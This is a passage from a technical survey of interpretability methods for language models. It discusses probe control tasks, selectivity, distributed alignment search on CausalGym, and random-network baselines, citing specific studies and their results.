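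They chose the tuned settings by hand, considering both accuracy and selectivity. For the bilinear probe, they chose a setting with 91.0% accuracy and a selectivity of 7.9, although dropout gave 90.4% accuracy and a selectivity of 16.7. Control tasks don't determine how much accuracy is worth giving up for selectivity.

The MLP also often tagged singular proper nouns ending in -s as plural, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", while the linear probe did this much less. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLP combined separate cues for proper nouns and plurals into a distinction that the model may not represent. This would be a serious fault in a probe meant to find where a model stores grammatical number.

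### Comparing two layers of ELMo

Several earlier studies found that part-of-speech probes do slightly better on ELMo's first layer than on its second. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was also more accurate on the first layer, at 97.2% compared with 96.6% on the second. But its selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4 compared with 26.0, because control accuracy was six points lower there.

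Their explanation is that a probe can identify the word more easily from the first layer because that layer is closer to the input. Knowing the word helps a lot in predicting its part of speech, which may explain the first layer's small lead.

The explanation is plausible, but selectivity can't prove it. A probe that can memorise 71% of random labels may not have used that ability on the real task, so the control score doesn't measure how much of the real score came from memorisation. The reversal also doesn't hold for the bilinear probe on dependency edges, where the first layer had higher accuracy (89.7% vs. 84.5%) and higher selectivity (6.7 vs. 6.2).

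### The case for using the best probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that researchers shouldn't restrain probes at all. They define the goal of probing as estimating the mutual information between a tag T and a representation R, which is how much knowing R reduces uncertainty about T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

Here H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known. Nobody can compute H(T | R) directly, but a probe's average loss on new data equals H(T | R) plus the KL divergence between the true probabilities and the probe's predictions. Since that divergence is never negative, H(T) minus the loss never overstates the information R carries about the tag, apart from sampling error. The probe with the lowest loss therefore gives the closest estimate. On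 this view, it makes no sense to ask whether the representation encodes the tag or the probe learned it, because a probe can only learn to extract what the representation already contains.

Pimentel and colleagues also object to the control task itself. Real words can be ambiguous ("love" can be a noun or a verb), but the control task gives each word a single label. Its best solution is therefore a lookup table with no trained parameters, unlike that of a language task. They also question penalising a probe for memorising, since learning words is largely memorisation.

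In place of random labels, they propose a control function, which leaves the labels alone and removes information from the representation. Theirs replaces each word's vector in context with a vector that depends only on the word. The gain is the information lost by doing so:

gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R),

where c is the control function. For English parts of speech, H(T) is 3.61 bits. With vectors from fastText, a method that ignores context, 0.39 bits of uncertainty remain. With vectors from BERT, a model that reads the whole sentence, 0.23 remain. The gain is 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the total. For dependency labels, the largest gain in eleven languages was 12%, again in English.

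Removing information can't help a perfect probe predict the tag, so the true gain is never negative. Yet the estimated gain over fastText on parts of speech was zero or negative in six of the eleven languages, including −0.13 bits in Turkish. Although Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 neural probes for each estimate and kept the best, the errors were as large as many of the gains they were trying to measure.

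Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the distinction that Pimentel and colleagues reject. The same equation can be rearranged as

loss = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL,

so a low loss can reflect either an informative representation or a probe that fits well. They also show that selectivity (measured by loss) and gain have nearly the same error if the randomisation is perfect, meaning that the control labels are independent of the representation. This is a strong assumption. Hewitt and Liang's labels depend on the word, and the representation reveals the word.

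Across more than 10,000 probe settings, Zhu and Rudzicz found rank correlations between the two criteria of only 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. They describe this as close agreement because the accuracy and loss versions of a single criterion correlated just as weakly. These low correlations suggest instead that all these measures rank probes rather differently.

For localization, the best reply to Pimentel and colleagues is their own theorem that a sentence's vectors in BERT contain exactly as much information about its syntax as the sentence does, because one could in principle reconstruct the sentence from them. A perfect probe given all the vectors for "The author near the senators" could therefore work out the subject's number even if the model never had. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and conclude that perfect probes can be used to learn about language but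 not about representations. They suggest that researchers should instead study how easily information can be extracted, though they don't define ease of extraction.

Someone looking for a causal variable wants to know whether the model has already computed it and stored it in a form its later layers can use. Restricting the probe provides a crude test of this, which an unrestricted probe does not. Other researchers have tried to measure ease of extraction more directly, using description length or the trade-off between a probe's accuracy and its complexity.

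### A probe that memorises through the model

Hewitt and Liang assumed that a representation holds nothing useful for predicting random labels, so that control accuracy measures only the probe. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found a case where this assumption fails.

Their method has no classifier on top of the model. They give GPT-2 a sentence followed by the word to be tagged, and the model answers with a symbol that stands for a tag. The model's weights stay frozen. Training adjusts only a prefix, which for this task is 200 artificial tokens placed before the text. Li and colleagues compared this prompt-based probe with two ordinary ones, on the trained GPT-2 and on a copy with randomly reset weights:

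| Probe | Trained: real task | Trained: control | Selectivity | Reset: real task | Reset: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 94.28% | 74.48% | 19.80 | 13.14% | 7.66% |
| MLP | 94.01% | 69.58% | 24.43 | 47.89% | 45.71% |
| Logistic regression | 89.56% | 48.75% | 40.81 | 38.84% | 35.76% |

The prompt has the worst selectivity of the three probes, but results on the reset model suggest that it is the best. On that model, the prompt does barely better than always giving the most common tag (12.58%), while the other two probes learn a good deal from representations that contain no knowledge of English.

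Li and colleagues use the last column to resolve the conflict. All three probes did much worse on the control labels when the model was random, so control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe. A trained model may make words easier to tell apart, which helps with any task that assigns labels to words, even a meaningless one.

This is a sound objection to treating control accuracy as a property of the probe alone, but it's less clear that the prompt is the more selective probe. A prefix steers the model's own computation, and Li and colleagues suggest that noise in a random model may prevent the prefix from learning anything. If so, the low scores on the reset model are weak evidence about what the prefix can learn in a trained model, where it fit 74% of arbitrary labels. Selectivity is probably safest for comparing probes on the same representation, and even then it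 measures the probe and the model together.

### Choosing a control that fits the shortcut

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), by Barez, Wu and colleagues, recommends that probing studies report control-task baselines and use the least expressive probe that is adequate. But control tasks with random word labels guard against only one shortcut, recognising the word, so they are a useful baseline only if that shortcut would help with the real task.

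In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) trained probes for 12 concepts at 19 points in the training of two Pythia models. Selectivity was negative throughout for two of the concepts, the length of a word's dependency arc and its depth in the sentence's tree. Both depend heavily on context, while the control labels require only the word's identity, which is easy to read from the residual stream. Yet selectivity for both rose steadily during training, so a negative value doesn't mean that the model has learned nothing about the concept.

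The opposite happened with five concepts based on word frequencies. The training and test sets had no words or word sequences in common, so memorising labels could not help on the test set. The control probes did worse than guessing the average, so their scores were negative, and subtracting them made selectivity higher than the score on the real task.

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) left out control tasks in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* because they kept every test word out of the training set. Their probes predicted how many times a letter occurs in a word, and memorising whole words couldn't help with words the probes hadn't seen. But splitting the data by whole words doesn't stop a probe from memorising parts of words. If a tokenizer splits both "organization" and "realization" so that they end in "ization", a probe can learn that this ending contributes two i's. Datta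 and colleagues prevented this when they probed individual tokens, because they kept the training and test tokens separate too.

When each item appears only once, random labels amount to a chance baseline, and a probe can beat chance but still be inaccurate. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021) predicted the coordinates of cities from language model representations. The control shuffled the coordinates among the cities ten times, and the score was 1 − (real error / control error). A one-layer MLP on the larger BERT model scored 0.585 for cities, but the probes' predictions were typically off by 2,500 to 5,000 kilometres.

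For subject-verb agreement, the obvious shortcut for a probe is to use the last word before the verb. Wang and colleagues therefore tied the control label to the last token of the sentence opening, regardless of whether the subject was singular or plural. They used about 30,000 sentences with one to four distractors like "senators". A rule that looks up the last token and predicts its most common training label was right 84.7% of the time, compared with 66.9% for always guessing the more common label. The 84.7% figure is a benchmark for how accurate a probe could be using the last word alone.

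In other tasks, a probe can use a token's position as a shortcut. *Refit the Probe* (2026) studies models that track a changing state, such as whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. Its control assigns the whole series of labels from one sequence to another. This keeps each position's label frequencies and the way labels follow one another, but breaks the link between labels and input. On the odd-or-even task, control probes scored between 49.8% and 50.2%, while real probes scored at least 99.97%.

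Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, use two controls for position. They had models solve problems step by step and saved the activation at each generated token. They then put each activation into a second run, in which the model had to answer immediately, and labelled it "recovering" if the answer was correct and "failed" if not. They used a linear probe to predict this label from the activation. Position needs controlling because earlier activations recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe might do well just by detecting how far into the solution an activation occurred.

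Suppose that at the twentieth token, three of ten problems have a recovering activation. The controls treat this position differently:

- The origin control gives all ten activations the same random label. A probe can succeed only by recognising the position and memorising its label, so this is Hewitt and Liang's task with positions in place of words.
- The within-position control keeps three "recovering" labels and seven "failed" ones but deals them out at random. A probe can succeed only by learning how often each position recovers the answer.

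The origin control tests whether the probe could have reached its score by memorising an arbitrary label for each position. The within-position control tests whether the real tendency of early positions to do better could explain the score.

On average, the probe performed better on the real tasks than on either control. Over 25 tasks, its mean AUROC for LLaMA 3.1 8B was 0.836, compared with 0.615 on the origin control and 0.552 on the within-position control (0.5 is chance). The selectivities, which are the differences between the real-task and control scores, were 0.221 and 0.284. For Qwen 2.5 7B, they were 0.197 and 0.263.

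Some individual results are weaker than the averages. On a multistep arithmetic task, LLaMA's probe scored 0.879, but the within-position control reached 0.699, so position alone was quite informative. On a task about judging causes, Qwen's probe scored only 0.524 and beat the within-position control by 0.042.

A probe could also score well by detecting easy problems, if most activations recover the answer on those problems and few do on hard ones. Neither control rules this out, because both remove the label's relationship to the problem as well as to the activation. Mehrafarin and Konstas tested each probe on problems it hadn't seen, which stops it from memorising particular problems but not from learning general signs of an easy one. Shuffling the labels within each problem would test for this, since it would keep each problem's success rate but randomise which of its activations are labelled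 as recovering the answer.

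## Control tasks for interventions

Hewitt and Liang's arbitrary labels suit probes, which classify activations. Methods such as DAS change which word the model predicts, so their control task needs arbitrary output words instead. If a method can swap activations between singular and plural sentences to switch the model's prediction between two words unrelated to number, some of its success at switching between "is" and "are" may come from its ability to fit arbitrary outputs.

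### "Dog" and "give"

The idea comes from *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023), which introduces Boundless DAS, a version of DAS that also learns how many dimensions to swap. The paper studies Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter instruction-following model. Each prompt contains a price and a price range, and the model must answer "yes" if the price is in the range and "no" otherwise. One hypothesised algorithm checks the price against the lower and upper bounds separately. Swapping the subspaces learned for these two checks gave an IIA of 86% at the best site. The model answered 85% of unaltered prompts correctly.

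When reviewers asked whether these scores were well calibrated, Wu and colleagues also ran the method on a network of the same design with random weights. Its IIA ranged from 0% to 69%, while always giving the most common answer would score 66%. Where IIA was near 66%, the swap made "yes" or "no" more likely without distinguishing between them. They could also find a swap that moved probability to "dog" and "give" instead.

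The irrelevant-label control consists only of that last result, which is for the random network, not Alpaca, and has no score. It shows that DAS can push a network towards arbitrary words, but not that DAS can choose between them according to the input. It also doesn't show how much of the 86% on Alpaca comes from this ability to push towards arbitrary words.

### How CausalGym measures selectivity

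Arora and colleagues turned the idea into a measurement with CausalGym, a set of 29 tasks. They adapted 28 from SyntaxGym, an older collection of grammatical tests, and wrote one themselves. Four tasks concern agreement and seven concern licensing, where one word permits another, as "no" permits "ever" in "No consultant has ever". Six use garden-path sentences, which are easy to misread at first. Four test whether the model detects that a clause is subordinate, and eight involve dependencies between distant words. Each task is a template that generates pairs of sentence openings like the two about the senators.

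The comparison covers nine Pythia models, from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and seven methods that each supply one direction for the swap formula. Four of them are DAS, a linear probe, difference in means and PCA. The other three are:

- linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which multiplies the difference in means by the inverse of the activations' covariance matrix, so that directions with a lot of variation count for less;
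- k-means, which sorts the activations into two clusters without labels and takes the difference between the cluster centres;
- a random vector.

For each task, Arora and colleagues sampled 200 training pairs and added the reverse of each, with base and source exchanged, for a total of 400 examples. The 100 test examples are 50 new pairs and their reverses, and no test sentence occurs in the training set. Including the reverses balances the labels and makes the comparison fairer to methods that learn from single sentences, which would otherwise train on only one sentence from each pair.

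They fitted every method at every layer and at the last token of every region of the template, such as the subject noun or the preposition. Let O(l, r) be the average log odds-ratio on the test examples at layer l and region r. With L layers, a method's overall score is

score = (1/L) Σ max O(l, r),

where the maximum is over regions and the sum is over layers. If a two-layer model has scores of 5, 1 and 0 in the first layer's three regions and 0, 2 and 3 in the second's, the overall score is (5 + 3)/2 = 4. Only the best region counts because the information needn't be in every region of a layer.

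The control task keeps the sentences and their two classes but replaces the correct next words with "dog" and "give". In the gender task, for example, "he" becomes "dog" and "she" becomes "give". Writing C(l, r) for the log odds-ratio on the control task,

selectivity = (1/L) Σ max [O(l, r) − C(l, r)].

The subtraction comes before the maximum, so the region that counts towards selectivity may differ from the one that counts towards the score.

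### The ranking reverses

These are the results for pythia-1b, averaged over the 29 tasks. The third column converts the score into a multiple of the odds, and the last column divides that multiple by the one for the control task. Both columns are geometric means, because the scores are averages of logarithms.

| Method | Score | Odds multiplied by | Selectivity | Real multiple relative to control |
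|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 10.74 | 46,000 | 3.34 | 28 |
| Linear probe | 3.66 | 39 | 4.24 | 69 |
| Difference in means | 3.17 | 24 | 3.09 | 22 |
| k-means | 2.13 | 8.4 | 1.85 | 6.4 |
| PCA | 2.07 | 7.9 | 1.78 | 5.9 |
| LDA | 0.29 | 1.3 | 0.36 | 1.4 |
| Random vector | 0.03 | 1.0 | 0.04 | 1.0 |
| Full-vector swap | 4.23 | 69 | 4.29 | 73 |

DAS has by far the highest score, but the probe is more selective. At the regions where DAS has its best real scores, its control scores must average at least 10.74 − 3.34 = 7.40, because the difference between real and control scores is at most 3.34. So DAS multiplies the odds between "dog" and "give" by at least 1,600, while the probe multiplies the odds between the correct words by 39. Arora and colleagues conclude that much of DAS's advantage comes from its access to the model's output during training.

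The reversal depends on model size:

| Model | DAS score | Probe score | DAS selectivity | Probe selectivity | Difference-in-means selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 3.94 | 1.16 | 1.84 | 1.38 | 1.24 |
| 31M | 5.82 | 2.22 | 2.75 | 2.63 | 2.03 |
| 70M | 7.60 | 2.70 | 2.87 | 2.86 | 2.15 |
| 160M | 7.93 | 3.13 | 2.93 | 3.27 | 2.34 |
| 410M | 10.24 | 3.69 | 3.96 | 4.20 | 3.33 |
| 1B | 10.74 | 3.66 | 3.34 | 4.24 | 3.09 |
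| 1.4B | 9.58 | 3.48 | 2.99 | 4.08 | 3.21 |
| 2.8B | 8.88 | 3.72 | 2.57 | 4.15 | 3.31 |
| 6.9B | 9.95 | 3.42 | 2.48 | 3.79 | 2.85 |

DAS is slightly more selective than the probe in models with up to 70 million parameters, though the difference at 70 million is only 0.01, which is effectively a tie. From 160 million parameters the probe is more selective, and from 1.4 billion even difference in means is more selective than DAS.

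The averages hide large differences between tasks. In pythia-1b, the probe is more selective than DAS on 19 of the 29 tasks, including all seven licensing tasks, but DAS is more selective on all four subordination tasks. On "The author near the senators", DAS has the higher score (5.81 against 4.78) and the probe has the higher selectivity (6.26 against 4.74).

The control is most useful on tasks that the model can't do. One task embeds a dependency under four verbs of saying or thinking, and pythia-1b gets it right only 54% of the time, where chance is 50%. The probe and the full-vector swap both score 0.57 on it, a multiple of 1.8. DAS scores 5.79, a multiple of about 330, but its selectivity is only 0.96. A reader who saw only the DAS score would conclude that the model had a strong mechanism for a task it performs barely above chance.

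### When selectivity is higher than the score

The probe's selectivity on pythia-1b (4.24) is higher than its score (3.66). Selectivity is computed by subtracting control scores from real scores, so this can only happen if some control scores are negative. Suppose the best real score in a layer is 5 but the largest difference between real and control scores is 6.5. The real score in the region with that difference is at most 5, so the control score there must be −1.5 or lower. A negative control score means the swap has made the base's control word more likely relative to the source's, which is the opposite of the control task's goal.

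Of the fitted methods, only DAS depends on which output words the task uses. The others, including the probe, swap along the same direction in both tasks. Their control scores therefore measure a side effect of the real swap on the odds between "dog" and "give", which the probe was not trained to produce.

Those two words aren't neutral. In one task, the openings are "What the young man did was" and "What the young man ate was", and the expected next words are "make" and "for". Like "make", "give" fits after the first opening but not the second. On this task, the probe has a score of 5.59 and a selectivity of 11.38, while the full-vector swap, which involves no training, has a score of 6.04 and a selectivity of 12.31. The control probably paired "give" with the "ate" sentences, so a swap that correctly made a verb more likely produced a negative control score, and subtracting that score raised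 the selectivity. "Give" is also a plural verb form, so it fits "the authors" better than "the author", which may explain why the probe's selectivity exceeds its score on the number task too.

Exchanging the two control words would reverse the sign of every control score for these methods. The control scores under the two assignments cancel when both are measured at the same region, so in any layer the two selectivities must add up to at least twice the best real score. For the probe on pythia-1b, selectivity under the opposite assignment is therefore at least 2 × 3.66 − 4.24 = 3.08, so it could be lower or higher than DAS's published 3.34. DAS would learn a new direction for the exchanged words, so its own selectivity might rise or fall.

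The probe's lead of 0.90 on pythia-1b is thus partly due to chance in which word was paired with which class. Leaving out the two tasks with "What the young man did was" reduces it to 0.52. The reversal looks more robust in larger models. At 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, the probe's lower bounds of 3.29 and 3.05 exceed DAS's published selectivities of 2.57 and 2.48. DAS loses most of its large lead in raw scores because its own control scores are high, so that loss doesn't depend on the pairing either.

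### Real classes, arbitrary outputs

The control changes the outputs but keeps the distinction between singular and plural subjects in the inputs. DAS still has to switch between "dog" and "give" based on that distinction, and it can use the model's information about grammatical number to do so.

For example, suppose activations have two coordinates and the plural activation minus the singular one is (4, 0), so only the first coordinate carries number. Suppose also that the later layers raise the log odds of "give" over "dog" by 3 for each unit of the second coordinate, which is the same in both sentences. Replacing the whole singular activation with the plural one then has no effect on those odds. But if DAS chooses the direction (0.707, 0.707), the two activations differ by 4 × 0.707 = 2.83 along it, so swapping only along this direction adds 2.83 × (0.707, 0.707) = (2, 2). The second coordinate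 rises by 2 and the log odds by 6, which multiplies the odds by about 400. The swap uses the number difference in the first coordinate to change the second, which doesn't carry number in an ordinary run.

If the two activations had been identical, no direction could have done this. A high control score therefore shows that a method can connect a real distinction to an arbitrary output, but not whether it could also have created the distinction. The control may penalise DAS more at sites where the model represents number clearly, because a clear difference gives DAS more to redirect. Hewitt and Liang's control has the opposite limitation, since it tests arbitrary distinctions between inputs and doesn't involve the model's output.

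These methods have freedom on the output side because their training criterion uses only the answer that an intervention should produce, as Muratore and Mathis (2026) point out in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) measure this freedom without arbitrary labels. They use the full-vector swap as a reference because it involves no learning and transfers only what the network itself computed at that site. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of swapping perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of swapping all of it. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the full-vector swap only if swapping the rest of the activation has an opposing effect. In the example, the direction (0.707, −0.707) has an effect of −6, which cancels the +6.

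On CausalGym, DAS scores a median of two to three times as high as the full-vector swap. Most of this excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the objective, training DAS to match the effect the network itself produces. This agrees with Arora and colleagues' explanation but makes it more precise. Both versions use the model's output during training, so access to the output can't be the whole problem. Most of the excess comes from the usual cross-entropy loss, which keeps rewarding larger effects without limit.

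The excess also affects where researchers locate a variable. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (2025) adopts CausalGym's one-direction DAS and its log odds-ratio, and cites DAS's first place in that benchmark, which was in raw scores, not selectivity. It treats the highest score across layers as the best localization of a syntactic feature. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that, inside the network, DAS also exceeds the full-vector swap at sites where the swap has no significant effect. A high DAS score alone is therefore weak evidence that the model keeps the feature at that site.

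### Problems with subtracting

Subtracting the control score assumes that a shift in the odds between "dog" and "give" is comparable to an equal shift between "is" and "are". But the answer words' starting probabilities differ greatly between the two tasks. If the model assigns "are" a probability of 0.1 before training, that example contributes 2.3 to the DAS loss. If it assigns "give" a probability of one in a million, the contribution is 13.8. DAS has 100 updates on each task. On the control task, many of them may make both words more likely, which lowers the loss without changing the odds between them. Wu and colleagues saw something similar in their random network, where some swaps favoured the answer words without distinguishing them. The control score may therefore understate what DAS could do with more training.

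Selectivity also depends on the strength of an intervention. If doubling the length of a push doubles its effect on both the real task and the control, it also doubles the selectivity. Suppose one method scores 10 on the real task and 7 on the control, while another scores 3.5 and 0.5. Both have a selectivity of 3, but the first multiplies the odds between the arbitrary words by 1,100 and the second by 1.6. Dividing the control score by the real score would separate these two methods, giving 0.70 and 0.14. For DAS on pythia-1b, this ratio is at least 0.69. But ratios are unstable when the real score is near zero and hard to interpret when the control score is negative.

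Selectivity has a more basic problem as a measure of localization. In all six models with at least 160 million parameters, the full-vector swap is more selective than any of the seven methods. It scores well because it cannot be trained to fit "dog" and "give", yet it localizes nothing within the vector. Selectivity is a fair basis for comparing methods only if they swap equally small parts of the vector, as CausalGym's seven do.

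### Other controls

A simple improvement would be to repeat the control with many random word pairs, each in both orders. This would still measure freedom on the output side, but the result would depend less on the meaning and grammar of two particular words. Other controls would measure something else:

| Control | What changes | What a bad result would show |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary output words | "is" and "are" become unrelated words | The method can connect a real distinction to any output |
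| Shuffled classes | Each noun form gets "is" or "are" at random | The method can fit individual nouns |
| Untargeted attribute | Nothing, but researchers also measure a second attribute | The swapped part carries other information too |
| Unrelated real task | Researchers repeat the intervention on another task | The intervention disrupts the model in general |

With shuffled classes, "author" and "pilots" might get "is", while "authors" and "pilot" get "are". Swapping along a true number direction would then give the right result for "author" and "authors" but the wrong one for "pilot" and "pilots", so its average effect over many nouns should be about zero. A clearly positive score would mean that the method had fitted particular nouns. As with Hewitt and Liang's labels, the test sentences would have to reuse the training nouns. Unlike the control with "dog" and "give", this one would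 also give the probe and difference in means new labels to fit, so it would test their freedom as well as DAS's. It would not test freedom on the output side, because the outputs would still be the real verbs.

*HyperDAS* (2025) uses the RAVEL benchmark, which measures how interventions affect an entity's untargeted attributes. Its Cause score is the share of interventions that change the targeted attribute, and its Iso score is the share that leave an untargeted attribute unchanged. For example, changing a city's country shouldn't also change its language. A full-vector swap should do badly on Iso because it carries over everything, so this control penalises the kind of intervention that selectivity favours. However, a direction that changes the targeted attribute by an artificial route could still pass if it left the other measured attributes unchanged.

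*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) uses an unrelated real task as a control for ablation, which disables a component instead of swapping its activation. Disabling five attention heads selected for a copying task had an average effect of 0.412 nats (units of natural logarithm) on new examples. Random sets of heads averaged 0.029, and none of 1,000 sets matched the selected heads. Subtracting the effect on an arithmetic task left 0.139 nats. For random sets, this difference averaged 0.011, with 5th and 95th percentiles of −0.130 and 0.163, so the selected heads fell within the ordinary range of random ones. The paper therefore calls the evidence that their effect is specific to copying suggestive but not conclusive.

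CausalGym's selectivities have no comparable range, so it is hard to tell whether a difference such as 3.34 versus 4.24 is larger than the choice of control words would produce by chance. Repeating the control with many word pairs would provide such a range.

Researchers can also change the answer words while keeping the learned direction fixed. Wu and colleagues did this with Alpaca by training on prompts that asked for "yes" or "no" and testing on prompts that asked for "True" or "False". The best IIA was 83%, almost equal to the model's 84% accuracy on the new prompts. A subspace that only pushed the model towards the word "yes" would have failed. Scores dropped at the last token in the top few layers, where the model has probably begun to turn its decision into a particular word. This test separates a variable from the answer it leads to, but it needs a model that follows instructions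 about which words to use. With a sentence opening such as "The author near the senators", researchers cannot ask for a different pair of verbs.

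## Randomly initialised models and random directions as baselines

A null model is a network altered so that the mechanism under study is absent, and the simplest one has random weights. Testing a method on a random network keeps the real task but removes what the network has learned, whereas a control task keeps the trained network and replaces the labels. If a method finds a variable for "the subject is plural" as easily in a random network as in a trained one, its score is not evidence that training produced that variable.

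### What an untrained network keeps

A language model with random weights has no systematic tendency to put "is" after "The author near the senators". *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (Parra, 2026) notes that such a model still has a tokenizer learned from text, positional structure, attention that carries information forward from earlier tokens, and random non-linear functions of the input. The researcher then fits a probe or regression on top of these.

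A linear probe can succeed on this material because random layers destroy little information. Let e be the vector for a word, and suppose a random layer turns it into We, where W is a random square matrix. If a probe with weights a works on e, then a probe with weights a′ = (W⁻¹)ᵀa works equally well on We, because

a′ · We = a · e.

A random square matrix almost always has an inverse, so such a probe exists. Real layers also contain non-linear steps, but each layer adds its output to the residual stream, which still contains e. Random attention mixes earlier tokens into later positions, so a probe at "senators" may also recover whether the subject was "author" or "authors".

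With 100 nouns and 2,048 dimensions, a probe can classify the nouns seen in training by recognising each word and memorising which random vectors belong to plurals. It should fail on new nouns, because the untrained vectors for "authors" and "pilots" have no more in common than those for "author" and "pilots", unless the tokenizer splits off the plural ending as its own token.

The difference between the trained and untrained scores therefore measures how much easier training made it for that probe to read the variable from those inputs. It doesn't measure an amount of information, since no layer can contain more information about the sentence than the sentence itself. It also doesn't show where the rest of the trained score comes from. If a probe scores 70% on the untrained model and 95% on the trained one, training added 25 points, but the other 70 points of the trained model's score need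 not come from memorised words. If the probe scores 95% on both, the trained model may still have developed a number variable that this test can't detect.

Parra's own study shows why the subtraction matters. It trained 25 small GPT-2 models on English stories or on one of four kinds of code, then used their activations to predict people's brain responses to language. On one dataset, the average correlation between predicted and actual responses was 0.266 for the code models, 0.274 for three untrained models and 0.325 for the English models, so the code models' score isn't evidence that code teaches a model about language. On another dataset, the averages were 0.069 for code, 0.064 for untrained models and 0.122 for English. The raw scores differ greatly between the datasets, but the gain from English training is similar (0.051 and 0.057).

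### Which null answers which question

Random weights are only one possible null. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends several, and recommends that researchers report which one they used, because each null tests a different explanation of the score.

| Null | What it removes | Question |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | Everything learned except the tokenizer | Does the score depend on training at all? |
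| All weights random except the embeddings | What the layers learned | Is the information already in the word vectors? |
| One block reinitialised | What that block learned | Does the result depend on this block? |
| Activations rotated at random | Their alignment with particular neurons | Does the method rely on the neuron axes? |
| Labels shuffled | The link between inputs and labels | Could the method fit any labels this well? |
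| Early checkpoint | What the model learned later | Did the variable appear after this point? |
| Random directions in the trained model | The choice of direction | Would any direction do? |

Some of these baselines don't test some methods. Rotating the activations doesn't change the accuracy of an ordinary linear probe, because the probe's weights can rotate with them. Shuffling the labels is too lenient if the concern is that the probe relies on word identity, since a probe on an untrained network can easily beat the shuffled-label baseline on nouns from the probe's training data.

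The term "random weights" is also ambiguous. It can mean the weights the network had before training, which differ from the trained weights in scale as well as in learned structure. It can also mean new weights drawn with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix, which removes the learned structure but keeps the scale.

### Random directions in a trained model

To a first approximation, swapping along a direction a changes the log odds by

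(Δ · a)(a · g),

where Δ is the source activation minus the base activation and g is the gradient of the log odds at that site. Averaged over random directions in d dimensions, this equals (Δ · g)/d, while swapping the full vector gives Δ · g. In pythia-1b, a random direction should therefore have 1/2,048 of the full effect on average.

Arora and colleagues measured similarly small scores for random directions, between 0.01 and 0.05 across CausalGym's nine models and far below DAS. Beating a random direction is thus a very low bar, and it doesn't test for fitting. DAS starts from a random direction, and in a tuning run on the 70-million-parameter model, its score rose from 0.02 to 7.21 in the first 25 updates. That rise could come from finding a number direction or a shortcut through the later layers, and the random direction's score is the same in either case.

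Random choices are a more useful baseline for larger subspaces and IIA. When Wu and colleagues replaced the learned rotation in Alpaca with a random one, IIA for the algorithm that checks both price bounds fell from 83% to 53% at one central site. They also tested two algorithms that they concluded Alpaca does not use, one based on the midpoint of the price range and one that treats the range as a single variable. These reached 70% and 72% at their best sites, but a random rotation scored about 60% for both.

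### DAS on untrained networks

A stricter test is to run the whole DAS procedure on a network with no mechanism to find. Wu and colleagues used a randomly initialised LLaMA-7B, which got almost none of the price questions right. DAS was barely more accurate than always giving the most common answer, so it did little more than make the network say "yes" or "no", though that is still a large change for a network that otherwise produced neither.

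Wu and colleagues also found that IIA fell to 0% on all the robustness checks that Alpaca's subspaces had passed, and when they applied the learned subspace to a second random network. The failed robustness checks are good evidence that the fit was accidental. The failure on the second network is weaker evidence. Even trained models need not have matching coordinates if they started from different points, so a subspace learned in one would probably also fail in another.

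Arora and colleagues saw the same problem in CausalGym. They ran DAS on checkpoints of pythia-1b for two tasks and found causal effects at every checkpoint, including the one before any training. They report this as an observation and give no overall score for the untrained model that could be subtracted from the trained model's.

The approximation above explains how DAS can do this. Over all directions of length one, the largest value of (Δ · a)(a · g) is

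(|Δ||g| + Δ · g)/2,

which DAS reaches by choosing a direction halfway between Δ and g. In an untrained network, Δ and g are unrelated, and two unrelated directions in 2,048 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/45. The full-vector swap then has an effect of about |Δ||g|/45, while DAS can reach about |Δ||g|/2, or 23 times as much. Difference in means has no such option. Its direction lies along Δ, so for a single pair its effect equals that of the full-vector swap. An untrained network therefore exposes freedom to fit the output in DAS, whereas for a probe it mainly exposes the ability to classify from word identity.

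The shortcut gets harder as the sentences become more varied. If there are n singular–plural noun pairs with unrelated random vectors, one direction must work for n perpendicular differences, and the largest equal effect it can have on all of them falls to |Δ||g|/(2√n). With 25 pairs, that is a fifth of the effect for one pair. Both of Arora and colleagues' checkpoint tasks are easy in this respect, because one always contrasts "No" with "The" and the other "that" with "who". This may partly explain why DAS found effects so readily. An agreement task with many nouns might give a lower score at initialisation.

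### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

An SAE's training uses neither labels nor the model's answers, so it can't exploit the later layers as DAS does. It can still find features in a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several altered versions of each:

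- the network at its true starting point;
- a network with all weights redrawn at the scale of the trained ones;
- the same, but with the trained embeddings kept;
- the trained network with fresh noise in place of each token's embedding, so that a word has no consistent vector.

Heap and colleagues scored the SAEs by automated interpretability, sampling 100 features per SAE. For each feature, a language model read examples that activate it and wrote a description. The model then used the description to judge whether marked tokens in new examples activate the feature. The score measures how well these judgements separated correct from incorrect markings.

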